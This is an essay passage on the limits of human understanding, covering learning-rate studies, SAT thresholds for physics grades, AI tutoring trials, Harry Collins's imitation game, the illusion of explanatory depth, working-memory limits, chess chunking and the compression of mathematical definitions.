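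Feynman's comparison with counting beans fits his explanation of reflection from glass much better than his explanation of the electron's magnetism. Counting beans will solve any subtraction, but his readers learn only enough to work out how a sheet of glass reflects light. They couldn't work out the electron's magnetism by any method, however slow. The lectures are also weak evidence about ordinary people, because those who attend physics lectures or buy *QED* are self-selected.

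### Practice and starting points

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, studied more than a million answers that students gave while practising in online courses, tutoring programs and educational games. After ordinary instruction, such as a lecture or a text, students typically got 65% of their first attempts at a skill right, and the middle half of students ranged from 55% to 75%.

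The researchers described each student's progress with a straight line:

log-odds of a right answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a bigger step than going from 50% to 55%. The model also allows some skills to be harder than others.

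Students differed a great deal in where they started but very little in how fast they improved. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, summarise the result by the number of practice attempts a student needed to reach 80%. When students were ranked by starting level, one a quarter of the way up needed about 13 attempts and one three quarters of the way up needed about 4. When they were ranked by learning rate, the figures were 8 and 7.

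*Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, found the same pattern in more than 15,000 students. All three work for Carnegie Learning, which sells tutoring software. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found a similar pattern in 612,000 interactions with a chemistry course at American two-year colleges. Students with weaker mathematics started lower on the mathematical topics but improved at nearly the same rate as the others.

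If this holds generally, almost anyone can learn advanced physics with enough practice. Koedinger and his co-authors conclude something similar, that learners with favourable conditions and enough practice will master advanced calculus. But most of their evidence comes from easier material. Of the 26 datasets that Lee and colleagues could obtain, 15 cover fractions, geometry or school algebra. Only one is labelled as physics, and it covers 104 college students and 12 skills.

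A bigger difficulty in judging what people can get from explanation is that the measurement begins after the explanation has ended. Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that a student who learns a lot from the lecture will start practice at a higher level, which the model will record as initial knowledge. He has taught calculus to unusually young pupils, and says that those with the same preparation differed widely in how quickly they saw that a derivative is the slope of a tangent line. One boy he tutored got the top mark in an advanced calculus exam after about 400 problems, while a class that had done about 4,000 averaged 3.6 out of 5. This is one teacher's experience with a handful of pupils, but his point about the measurement doesn't depend on it. The gap between 55% and 75% might come from earlier schooling, from differences in how much students learned from the same explanation,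 or from both.

Lee and colleagues also found that the similarity in learning rates depends on which answers they counted. When they used only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, the variation in starting levels hardly changed, but the variation in learning rates grew in 18 of the 20 datasets that allowed the comparison, by a median of 118%. One likely reason is that people improve quickly at first and then level off, so a line fitted to 300 attempts is flatter than a line fitted to ten. Also, many tutoring programs move students on as soon as they master a skill, so the fastest learners have the fewest recorded attempts.

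Combining their medians gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the first ten attempts, the average learning rate was 0.126 per attempt, and the standard deviation between students would be about 0.055. A student one standard deviation above average would improve about two and a half times as fast as one a standard deviation below. Lee and colleagues do not say that these figures are more accurate than the original ones, and they regard how much learning rates really vary as an open question.

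### The Oregon threshold

Hsu and Schombert, two physicists at the University of Oregon, found a much less encouraging result. In *Data Mining the University* (2010), they compared the grades of 4,420 graduates in twelve subjects with their scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. In most subjects, some students with low scores still earned excellent grades. But in physics and mathematics, nobody who scored below about 600 out of 800 on the math section averaged 3.5 (an equal mix of As and Bs) in advanced courses. They estimate that about 85% of the general population would score below 600.

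Hsu and Schombert (2010), in *Nonlinear Psychometric Thresholds for Physics and Mathematics*, had only 77 physics graduates and 60 mathematics graduates, and they call this "modest evidence" for a threshold. They note that many students with poor grades switch to other subjects, so they also looked at 826 term grades from the first calculus-based physics course, which many students take before they switch, and found almost the same threshold.

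They also explain how a smooth trend can produce a sharp threshold. The chance of an A in each course rises steadily with the test score, but a student needs about 8 As in 16 advanced courses to average 3.5. If the chance of an A is 50% in each course, the chance of getting at least 8 is about 60%. If it is 20%, the chance of getting at least 8 is only 0.7%. So the threshold comes largely from defining success as a 3.5 average, and there need not be any score below which physics suddenly becomes incomprehensible.

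Their calculation probably overstates how sharply success falls at lower scores, because it gives hard-working students with modest scores the same chance of an A as everyone else with those scores. Suppose half of a group have a 35% chance of an A in each course and the other half have a 5% chance. The average is still 20%, but about 8% of the group would get 8 or more As, over ten times as many as if everyone had a 20% chance.

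A grade average of 3.5 is also a high standard for understanding. Graduate schools ask for roughly that, and most physics graduates fall short of it. The physics graduates' mathematics scores averaged 647, with a standard deviation of 70. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a quarter of these graduates completed the degree with a score below 600.

Grading may also explain why other subjects seem to have no threshold. *Introductory Astronomy as a Measure of Grade Inflation* (2010) examined students' total scores in an introductory astronomy course at Oregon. Almost nobody with low SAT scores did well in the course, although students with similar SAT scores earned high grades in many other subjects. If other departments grade more generously, their grades could hide differences that a finer measure would show.

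Students can learn at similar rates and still end up with very different physics grades, because a course moves on at a fixed pace. If two students both improve by 0.09 log-odds per attempt, but one starts at 55% accuracy and the other at 75%, then after 8 exercises the first is at about 72% and the second at 86%. Advanced problems usually need several skills at once. If a problem needs five, and success in each is independent of the others, the first student solves about 19% of such problems and the second about 47%. The course then moves on to a topic that builds on this one.

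With more time the first student could catch up, unless the low start was a sign that the student gets less from explanations. Hsu and Schombert say the test might measure preparation, which a year of extra teaching could improve, or general ability, which would be much harder to change. They note that people who retake the test usually gain only 20 to 30 points on each part. But retaking a test is not the same as spending a year on the mathematics it covers, and they say only data from people who tried that could settle the question.

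### What better teaching adds

In 1998 the physicist Richard Hake compared 62 introductory mechanics courses covering more than 6,500 students. The students took a test of basic concepts before and after the course, with questions such as which forces act on a ball after it is thrown. Hake measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved, so a class that went from 40% to 55% scored 0.25, because it gained 15 of a possible 60 points. The 14 courses that relied on lectures averaged 0.23. The 48 in which students regularly worked on problems together and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48.

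The teachers sent in their own results, and those with good results were probably more likely to do so, but the difference was large. The lecture result is striking because teachers have had more than three centuries to learn to explain Newton's mechanics. After a whole course of lectures, a typical class still got wrong more than three quarters of what it had got wrong at the start. *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* gives the usual explanation, that students have to rebuild knowledge for themselves and cannot receive it intact from a teacher. Hills and Deutsch reached much the same view by philosophical argument.

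AI tutors can give each student the questions and feedback that used to require a small class. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested one at Harvard with 194 students in an introductory physics course, using lessons on surface tension and fluid flow. In the first week, half the students studied at home with the tutor while the others covered the same topic in a class built around group problem-solving. The next week they swapped. Students typically learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The tutor ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, so current systems could probably do better.

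The tutor beat an active class, which is already more effective than a lecture. But the students were at Harvard, the lessons were short and introductory, and the tests came straight afterwards. *The demographics of physics education research* (2017) found that participants in research on physics teaching also tend to have better mathematical preparation than physics students as a whole.

Results in schools are more mixed. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* covers four studies in high school physics that compared tutoring programs that adapt to the student with simpler ones. Three found no significant difference, though in one of them about 70 students used the programs for a single class period, which is very little time for a difference to appear. In the fourth, nearly 300 students studied electric circuits for a month, and those with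 the adaptive program averaged 7.37 on the test, compared with 6.07 for the others, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

Some of the newer research measures interest and confidence rather than understanding. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, a 2026 study of middle school pupils, describes earlier work in which chatbots made sixth-graders more interested in physics and mathematics and more confident in their own ability. Interest may keep pupils practising, but their feeling of having learned something is a poor guide to whether they have.

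### What an ordinary adult can reach

For parts of physics where a few simple rules produce the result, an ordinary adult can probably reach the third grade and use the idea on new cases. Reflection from glass, for example, requires school arithmetic, Pythagoras's theorem and a willingness to draw the arrows instead of only reading about them. The tutoring data give a rough idea of the practice involved. If a chapter taught 20 separate skills, and people improved at the rates Koedinger and colleagues found, a typical student would need about 140 exercises to reach 80% on all of them. A student who started strong would need about 80, and one who started weak about 260. Someone who would fall far behind in a university course might manage this easily at their own pace.

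Some of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is also accessible in this way. Taylor (1998) argues that anyone comfortable with calculus can study large parts of it by starting from the metric, a formula for distances and times near a planet or black hole. Some results don't even need calculus. A clock held still at a distance r from the centre of a non-spinning black hole runs slow by a factor of √(1 − R/r), where R is the radius of the black hole. At twice that radius the factor is 0.71, so the clock ticks 71 times while a distant one ticks 100 times. A person with a calculator can work out the factor at any other distance and see that the clock slows toward a stop as r approaches R. But finding the metric means solving Einstein's equations, which takes far more mathematics.

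It takes several years of mathematics and physics to follow the derivations and see why the arrows have the lengths they do or why the metric has its form. The Oregon graduates with modest test scores show that this doesn't require exceptional ability, but they were a selected group, since they had chosen physics and stayed with it. We can't tell from the tutoring data or the Oregon records whether most adults could do the same with good teaching and no deadline, because nobody in either group had unlimited time. It seems likely that many more people could do it than now try, and that the slowest would need more years than they could spare.

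Few people reach the fourth grade of understanding in advanced physics, where they could rebuild the theory and extend it, and even a good degree doesn't guarantee it. Most readers of *QED* will reach either the first grade or the third, depending mainly on whether they do the exercises. In conversation, someone who has only read the book may sound much like someone who has also done the exercises.

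## How can fluent talk be told apart from understanding?

Fluency is the ability to talk correctly about a subject. A mechanic who talks well about engines can usually mend one too, so listeners tend to take fluency as a sign of deeper knowledge. A British sociologist tested on himself how fluent a person can become without that deeper knowledge.

### A sociologist who passed as a physicist

Harry Collins, a sociologist of Cardiff University, began interviewing physicists who hunt for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly all their conferences and spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He has no physics degree. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, says he could not do a calculation, contribute to the physicists' papers or help build their equipment. But he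 could talk physics with them over lunch, and he came to think he understood the field well enough to make reasonable technical judgements.

To test this, Collins used a parlour game in which a judge tries to identify a pretender from written answers, the same game that inspired Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a specialist in the field answered. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. A news report, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), gives the same figures. *Another hoax in physics?* (Rivelles, 2006) and *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro* (Orzel, 2006), blog posts by two physicists about press coverage of the test, instead report that seven of the nine picked Collins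 as the physicist. In both accounts, at least seven of the nine judges failed to identify Collins.

One question concerned an interferometer, a detector that uses laser light to compare the lengths of two arms at right angles. A gravitational wave lengthens one arm while shortening the other. The question was whether a radio wave could do the same if the mirrors at the ends of the arms carried equal and opposite electric charges. It could, because a radio wave is an oscillating electric field, and a field at a suitable angle would push one mirror outward and the other inward. Answering takes no algebra, but it requires some idea of how the detector works and what both kinds of wave do.

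In 2015, after years of less contact with the field, Collins tested himself again with eight new questions. This time the questions also went to three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, so totals could range from 8 to 32. Each column below shows the average totals from one group of markers.

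| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |

The specialists rated Collins just below their own colleagues and well above the other physicists, whose general training did not make up for knowing little about this field. The social scientists with no background in the subject gave everyone much the same marks because they could not tell good answers from bad ones.

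### What Collins had learned

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, describe interactional expertise, a command of a specialist community's language that comes from long conversation with its members, without the ability to do their work. People who can do the work have contributory expertise. The language of tennis could not have developed without players, but Collins and Evans argue that one person could learn what playing involves just by talking to them. Some of their evidence comes from imitation games, in which blind people, who have spent their lives talking with sighted people, are much better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind.

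The standard is high because a community's talk includes things that nobody writes down. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his old signals to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists about it, he found that only he had read it. They had stopped taking Weber seriously, but an outsider could not have learned that from the paper, which looked respectable.

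An argument from 2000 shows what Collins could do. Barry Barish was directing LIGO, an American project to build interferometers with arms 4 kilometres long. He said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level, and that the big machines would gain another factor of 100 from their length alone, because a gravitational wave changes a longer arm by a larger amount. He concluded that no unknown source of noise could stop them from working.

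When Collins wrote up the conversation, he paused here and challenged readers who thought they had followed the physics to work out what he should say next. He had asked whether the prototype used power recycling, which increases the light in the arms by reflecting escaping light back in. It did not, and Barish agreed that the big machines would need more light. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement could introduce new noise. "Of course," said Barish, though he regarded such noise as a hard engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle. Collins had found a gap in an expert's argument, and he warned readers who could not have done the same that his clear writing might have given them the false feeling that they knew as much as he did.

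### Does that count as understanding?

Orzel was unimpressed, pointing out that good science writers often have no science degree and that the questions were purely qualitative. He also reported that the real specialist's jargon made the judges suspicious, because to them it sounded like someone trying too hard. Physics World's reviewer observed in *Spot the physicist* that a single mathematical problem would have exposed Collins, but the rules banned mathematical questions. Collins and Evans defended the ban by arguing that physicists do not use mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers, and that many do not need it at all. The reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

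The same reviewer would rather have a technical paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could pass the test. The other physicists' low scores in 2015 are weak evidence against this preference. But a referee can look things up and check a calculation, and the test measured neither skill.

Philosophers raised a different objection. Hubert Dreyfus had long argued that full understanding requires a body that engages with the world. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Evan Selinger challenges Collins to explain how a being without a body could become fluent in any language. Collins concedes that he had shown less than he thought about the body's irrelevance, but replies that even on Selinger's account people need very little of a body. Since nobody can feel gravitational waves, this dispute matters less for them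 than for surgery or tennis.

The critics are partly arguing about different grades of understanding. Collins could follow the physicists' arguments and apply their ideas to questions he had not seen before, if the answers needed no calculation. De Regt's test of whether a theory is intelligible to someone requires much the same ability, and Collins seems to pass it. But he could not rebuild the theory. He once tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, ended up in a heated argument with the physicists, and later called the attempt futile. His fluency came with real but limited understanding, and it took about ten years of conversation with people who could correct him.

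Most people who talk fluently about a subject have had much less correction. Collins and Evans give the example of parents who campaigned against the MMR vaccine, sure that they understood the science after reading about it and watching their own children. They had never spent time among the researchers, so they could not tell which papers specialists took seriously.

### Why people overrate their own understanding

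Collins had physicists to mark his answers, but people usually have only their own sense of whether they understand something. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that this sense is unreliable. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain.

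Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that when people are asked whether they know how a device works, they answer the easier question of whether they can use it. A writer at Meaningness tested his own understanding of can openers and lowered his rating of it from 6 to 3. He then noticed that two types he had used countless times, in the same way, worked on completely different principles.

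Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes the abstract of a study by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, which found that people became less sure they understood a government policy after explaining in detail how it would work. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy had no such effect, presumably because people can have plenty of reasons without knowing how the policy would work.

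Students can also solve many problems without understanding the concepts behind them. Kim and Pak (2002), in *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*, studied students who estimated that they had solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook physics problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but they still had many of the well-known difficulties with basic mechanics. A common mistake is to think that a ball thrown upwards carries an upward force from the hand. A student can calculate how high the ball goes without deciding which forces act on it.

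These students were the reverse of Collins, who could discuss the physics but not calculate. They used formulas fluently, so a teacher who looked only at their answers could be misled as easily as one who listens only to talk. Kim and Pak found little correlation between the number of problems students had solved and how well they understood the concepts. Every student had solved at least a few hundred problems, however, so the result does not show that those first few hundred were useless. *Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual understanding in Physics* found a similar split among low-performing mechanics students. After watching a worked solution to a hard problem, they tried another with the same structure, but solving it did not correlate with correctly answering a question about the concepts. The hundred or so exercises that might teach someone a chapter of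 physics will do so only if solving them requires understanding the idea.

Louis Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found that students in an introductory physics course at Harvard learned more from working through problems in class than from a highly polished lecture, but felt that they had learned more from the lecture. In the twelfth week of the course, half the students worked through problems while the other half heard a lecture on the same material. The groups then swapped for the next class. After each class the students took a 12-question test and rated how much they felt they had learned. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that actual learning and the feeling of learning were "strongly anticorrelated". According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, the team repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result.

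ANU's *Actively engaged students don’t realise how much they’re learning* lists the researchers' explanations: a lecture flows smoothly while a problem class feels messy, and beginners judge their own learning poorly and may not realise that the struggle is how they learn. More experienced students may judge better. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found that medical students, who already had a degree and a year of medical training, felt they had learned more from the active class.

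### What happens when an AI does the explaining

An AI's explanation, like the polished lecture, is often clear and complete, leaving the reader little to do. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared AI summaries with ordinary web search in seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Typically, participants read about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had learned from an AI wrote sparser and less original advice, and readers were less willing to follow it. This happened even when the AI summary and the web pages contained the same core facts. Melumad and Yun argue that people who search have to open pages, compare them and put the pieces together, and that a summary spares them this work.

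The AI users did at least sense that their own knowledge was shallower, and reported so. Gardening advice measures how much people took in and cared about, which is different from applying a difficult idea to a new case. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study closer to ordinary schoolwork, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods.

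Many other studies have found benefits. *The calculator analogy* reviews four meta-analyses from 2025, which pool the results of many experiments, and all four found that students who use chatbots tend to learn more. The results may differ because students use chatbots in different ways. The AI tutor that beat a good Harvard class kept students answering questions, whereas people can read a summary without answering any. If only an AI has found an idea, readers will have no independent web pages to compare, so exercises would have to replace the work of comparing them.

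### How words take the place of a model

In his 1985 memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, Richard Feynman describes teaching physics students in Rio de Janeiro. He gave them strips of polaroid, which lets through only light that vibrates in one direction, and asked how to find that direction for a single strip. Nobody knew. He told them to look at the light reflecting off the bay outside, and still nobody answered. Then he asked whether they had heard of Brewster's angle. They recited at once that it is the angle at which light reflecting from a medium with a refractive index is completely polarized, and they also knew the direction of polarization. But they saw that the light from the bay was polarized only after Feynman told them to look at it through the polaroid and turn the strip.

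Feynman concluded that the students had memorised everything without knowing what it meant. They had learned to connect words to other words, so the phrase "a medium with an index" did not make them think of water. They could answer a question worded like the textbook but not one about the bay, so an exam in the textbook's language would never have revealed the problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and rationality, describes how fluent talk can pass for understanding in his 2007 essay "Guessing the Teacher's Password". At nine, having read popular physics books including *QED*, he was proud of knowing that light is waves, although *QED* describes light as particles. Years later he spent three days thinking about the wave equation and realised that he had never known what physicists mean by a wave. A pupil like this who answers "waves" when the teacher asks what light is made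 of is using the word as a password, a sound that earns the teacher's approval. The pupil gets the same mark as a physicist would, but only the physicist can use the word to work out what light will do.

Yudkowsky also tells of a teacher who turns around a metal plate beside a radiator before the class comes in, so that the side facing the radiator is cool and the far side is warm. A student suggests that this might be because of heat conduction, which sounds like physics. But conduction should make the near side warmer, so a student who would have given the same answer if the near side were warm has explained nothing.

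These are anecdotes, and Feynman told his about thirty years later, but they fit what Kim and Pak measured. They also help explain why Collins did so much better than the students in Rio, although he too learned mainly from words. The people he talked to were using those words to build a machine, so they could correct him when he misused one.

### Tests that fluency alone does not pass

Asking for a prediction in a new case tests understanding because nobody can memorise answers to questions they have not met. Someone who has read about Feynman's arrows may remember that a thin sheet of glass reflects between 0 and 16% of the light, depending on its thickness. They can't work out from those numbers alone how much light is reflected when the sheet is fused to a thick block of the same glass. For that, they need to see that the sheet no longer has a back surface of its own, so only the front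 arrow matters and the reflection stays at 4% whatever the sheet's thickness.

The prediction has to come before the result, because people can invent an explanation for almost any result afterwards, as the student did with the metal plate. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends that scientists register their predictions before they collect data, which can expose gaps in their own understanding. The case also has to be new in substance, because changing the numbers in a familiar problem tests only whether someone remembers the formula.

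Even a correct prediction can come with a wrong explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives an example from the 1690s. The diarist Samuel Pepys asked Isaac Newton which is most likely: at least one six from 6 dice, at least two from 12, or at least three from 18. Newton correctly calculated that the first is most likely, with a chance of 66.5%, against 61.9% for the second. But he explained it wrongly, saying roughly that a player who needs two sixes gains nothing from a six that comes up alone.

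Changing one premise exposes the mistake. Suppose the dice have four sides and the players want fours. A player who needs two fours still gains nothing from a single one, so by Newton's reasoning the first bet should still be better. But the chance of at least one four from 6 dice is 82.2%, and the chance of at least two from 12 is 84.2%. His explanation left out the number of sides, although the answer depends on it. Asking what would change if a premise were dropped or altered tests understanding, because a person who has only memorised a conclusion does not know which premises it rests on.

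A similar test is to plant an error in an explanation. A false sentence can have the same vocabulary and confident tone as a true one, so the reader has to check it against a model of the subject. For example, an explanation of thin glass might include the claim that the thinnest sheets reflect the most light. A reader who has drawn the arrows knows that they cancel in a very thin sheet. The claim also fails a simpler check, because a sheet with zero thickness is no glass at all and should reflect nothing.

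The text should also contain surprising but true statements, or readers could find every error by objecting to everything. Collins failed this part of the test in 2015. One question was what noise a detector avoids by being underground, and he was sure that the physicists had answered it wrongly. He was thinking of the wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. Physicists had accepted that answer ten years earlier, but had since found the effect to be small and come to worry more about tiny ripples in the ground. Collins considers recognising a right answer nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one, and by that measure his knowledge had faded more than his own answers suggested.

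Asking people to explain an idea without its technical words tests their understanding because they can't just repeat those words. Feynman complained that a Brazilian textbook only explained one word with other words when it defined triboluminescence as the light that crystals give off when crushed. He would have told students to crush a lump of sugar with pliers in the dark and look for a bluish flash. In a 1966 talk to science teachers, he suggested asking pupils who have just learned a new word to say what they now know without using it. A pupil with a mental model of the idea can explain it another way, because the model connects to many things besides that word.

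Explaining an idea in plain words is probably the easiest of the tests to fake. People can memorise a plain explanation as easily as a technical one, or have a chatbot write it, and the judges in 2006 seem to have taken Collins's plain style as a mark of expertise. The test can also be unfair to people who do understand, since some mathematical terms stand for pages of definitions. After a good plain explanation, it is best to ask for a prediction.

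Collins also had experts to mark his answers. If nobody yet understands a superhuman idea, no human expert can say whether someone's plain account of it is right. But people can still compare a prediction with what happens, and if the idea is a mathematical proof, a computer can check whether a step that a reader rejects is wrong.

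## How complicated can an idea be before it no longer fits in a human head?

A person can know every word in an explanation and still fail to follow it because it has too many parts. The child who could not follow the forced checkmate had this problem, although he knew all the rules of chess. Psychologists have found that people can keep only a few parts in mind at once.

### About four things at a time

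In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller suggested, as a rough estimate, that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Nelson Cowan, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, reviewed many kinds of later evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and concluded that the real limit is three to five chunks. A chunk is a group of items that practice has bound together, so that it takes up one place in working memory. Few people can hold the nine letters FBICIAUSA separately, but an American reader sees three chunks. His later article *The Magical Mystery Four* gives the same range for young adults.

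Understanding an idea also means seeing how its parts affect each other. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998), Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed measuring mental capacity by how many things a person can relate to each other at once. Halford and three colleagues tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked 30 academics to complete sentences describing the patterns in bar graphs about everyday topics such as cakes.

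Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. That is an interaction between two variables. If that difference between carrot and chocolate is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, three variables interact. A fourth variable, such as price, might change how much icing changes how much flavour changes the preference for fresh cakes. Many readers will need to read that sentence twice, though it contains no difficult words.

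The participants were used to reading this kind of data. The researchers compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that used the same number of bars, to separate the difficulty of the relations from the amount of reading. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. They also became less confident as the problems got harder. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, quotes remarks such as "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track".

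Anyone with pencil and paper can calculate the size of a five-way interaction, but they may still have no idea what the number means for cakes. Each variable had two values, so a graph of the interaction needs 32 bars. To calculate its size, you subtract the bars in pairs, then subtract those 16 differences in pairs, and so on, for a total of 31 subtractions.

The study was small and used only one kind of problem. The researchers chose unfamiliar problems so that participants could not simplify them by chunking, which people do routinely in everyday life. A baker, for example, thinks of creaming the butter, sugar and eggs together as one step. Four is therefore a limit on the number of chunks people can handle, and each chunk can be large.

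### How chess masters remember more

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed that practice lets people fit more into a chunk. They let a master, a good club player and a beginner look at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. On average the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

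Chase and Simon suggest that the master recognised familiar groups of four or five pieces and held about five such groups in mind, rather than simply having a better memory. Short-term memory would then store only a label for each group, while the details stayed in long-term memory. The players' timing fits this account, since they tended to place several related pieces in quick succession and then pause for two seconds or more before the next group.

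Stronger chess players remember even random boards slightly better than weaker ones, contrary to Chase and Simon's famous result. In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) found that the strongest players recalled more pieces than the weakest in 12 of 13 experiments, the exception being Chase and Simon's own. The advantage was roughly one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five extra pieces on real positions. Chunking can explain this too, because a few familiar patterns will appear on a random board by chance, and a master knows more patterns.

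The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had earlier found that masters consider about as many possible moves as weaker players, but better ones. A master can follow the forced checkmate with much the same working memory as the child. The child has to keep track of the king, the pawns that block it and the rook that attacks it, while the master sees one familiar trap and has room left to think about what happens next.

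An explanation that contains four chunks for an expert may contain thirty items for a beginner. Giving the beginner the expert's words does not help much, because a word is useful only to someone who understands the concept it stands for. Feynman's students in Rio, for example, had learned the phrase "a medium with an index" without understanding what it meant.

### What a new concept does to an argument

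A shepherd who makes one scratch per sheep needs a million scratches to record a million sheep. The same number takes seven digits in ordinary numerals, and each extra digit lets the shepherd count ten times as many. In *Compression Is All You Need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) treat this notation as the model for how mathematics works. People can write very large things briefly by naming groups, and then groups of groups.

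Definitions in mathematics also build on one another. If each new term is defined using the previous one twice, the definitions all stay the same length, but the tenth term stands for 1,024 copies of the original term and the thirtieth for more than a billion.

Aksenov and colleagues looked for this pattern in Mathlib, a library of more than 460,000 definitions and theorems written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They counted how many layers of earlier entries each entry rested on, and how long the entry would be if someone replaced every name with its full meaning. Each extra layer roughly doubled the full length. The longest entry would have about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the entries as written stayed short, typically 50 to 120 words and symbols, whether they rested on a few layers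 or 300.

The same thing happens on a small scale in the proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k+1. One step cites Fermat's little theorem. Without the name, the author would have to write out a proof of the theorem there, and readers would have to keep the main argument in mind while they worked through it. Readers who already know the theorem can treat it as one chunk.

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026), Stan Letovsky suggests using this effect to measure how comprehensible a proof is. He proposes counting a proof's size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems, so that anything in the library adds only its name to the count. His doctoral thesis, on how computers might understand programs, included a program that replaced familiar patterns in other programs with names, in the hope of making those programs easier to understand. He points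 out that an AI can make a proof needlessly long by repeating a pattern it never names.

Readers can use a library entry without extra effort only if they have already learned it, and learning a definition well enough to use it as a chunk takes practice. The Mathlib figures also reflect how people write mathematics more than they reflect mathematics in general, because contributors break up long entries to make them easier to read and include only mathematics that someone wanted to write down. The figures show that people can work with enormous structures that divide into small layers, but some truths may not divide this way.

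### Truths that have no short description

The description length of a string of symbols, or its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros have a short description, because the program only needs an instruction to print 0 a million times. The first million digits of π also have one, because a short program can calculate them. Changing the programming language changes description lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long strings.

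Counting shows that most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible records, but at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁸⁹ = 2⁹⁹⁰ − 1 programs shorter than 990 bits. Each program prints at most one record, so fewer than one record in 1,024 has a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

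Counting also explains why chunking fails on a random chessboard. Suppose each side has a king, a queen, two rooks, a bishop, a knight and six pawns. Ignoring the rules of chess, these 24 pieces can be placed in more than 7 × 10³⁴ ways. Psychologists usually estimate that a master knows some 50,000 chunks, each a particular pattern in a particular place. Five of these chunks can describe at most about 3 × 10²³ boards, so they can fully describe fewer than one random board in 100 billion. Even if the master knew a million chunks, almost every random board would still have no full description in five chunks. Masters do well on real positions because the same patterns recur in real games.

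Some truths can't be packed into a few chunks, whatever concepts people invent. A correct record of 1,000 coin tosses is one example, but it contains nothing anyone would want to understand. Many truths of formal mathematics are just as dull. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) give the example of joining true statements in pairs with the word "and". Ten statements give about 100 pairs, which give about 10,000 pairs of pairs, and after five rounds there are about 10³² true statements that contain nothing new. If all the interesting truths were compressible, it would matter little that most truths are not.

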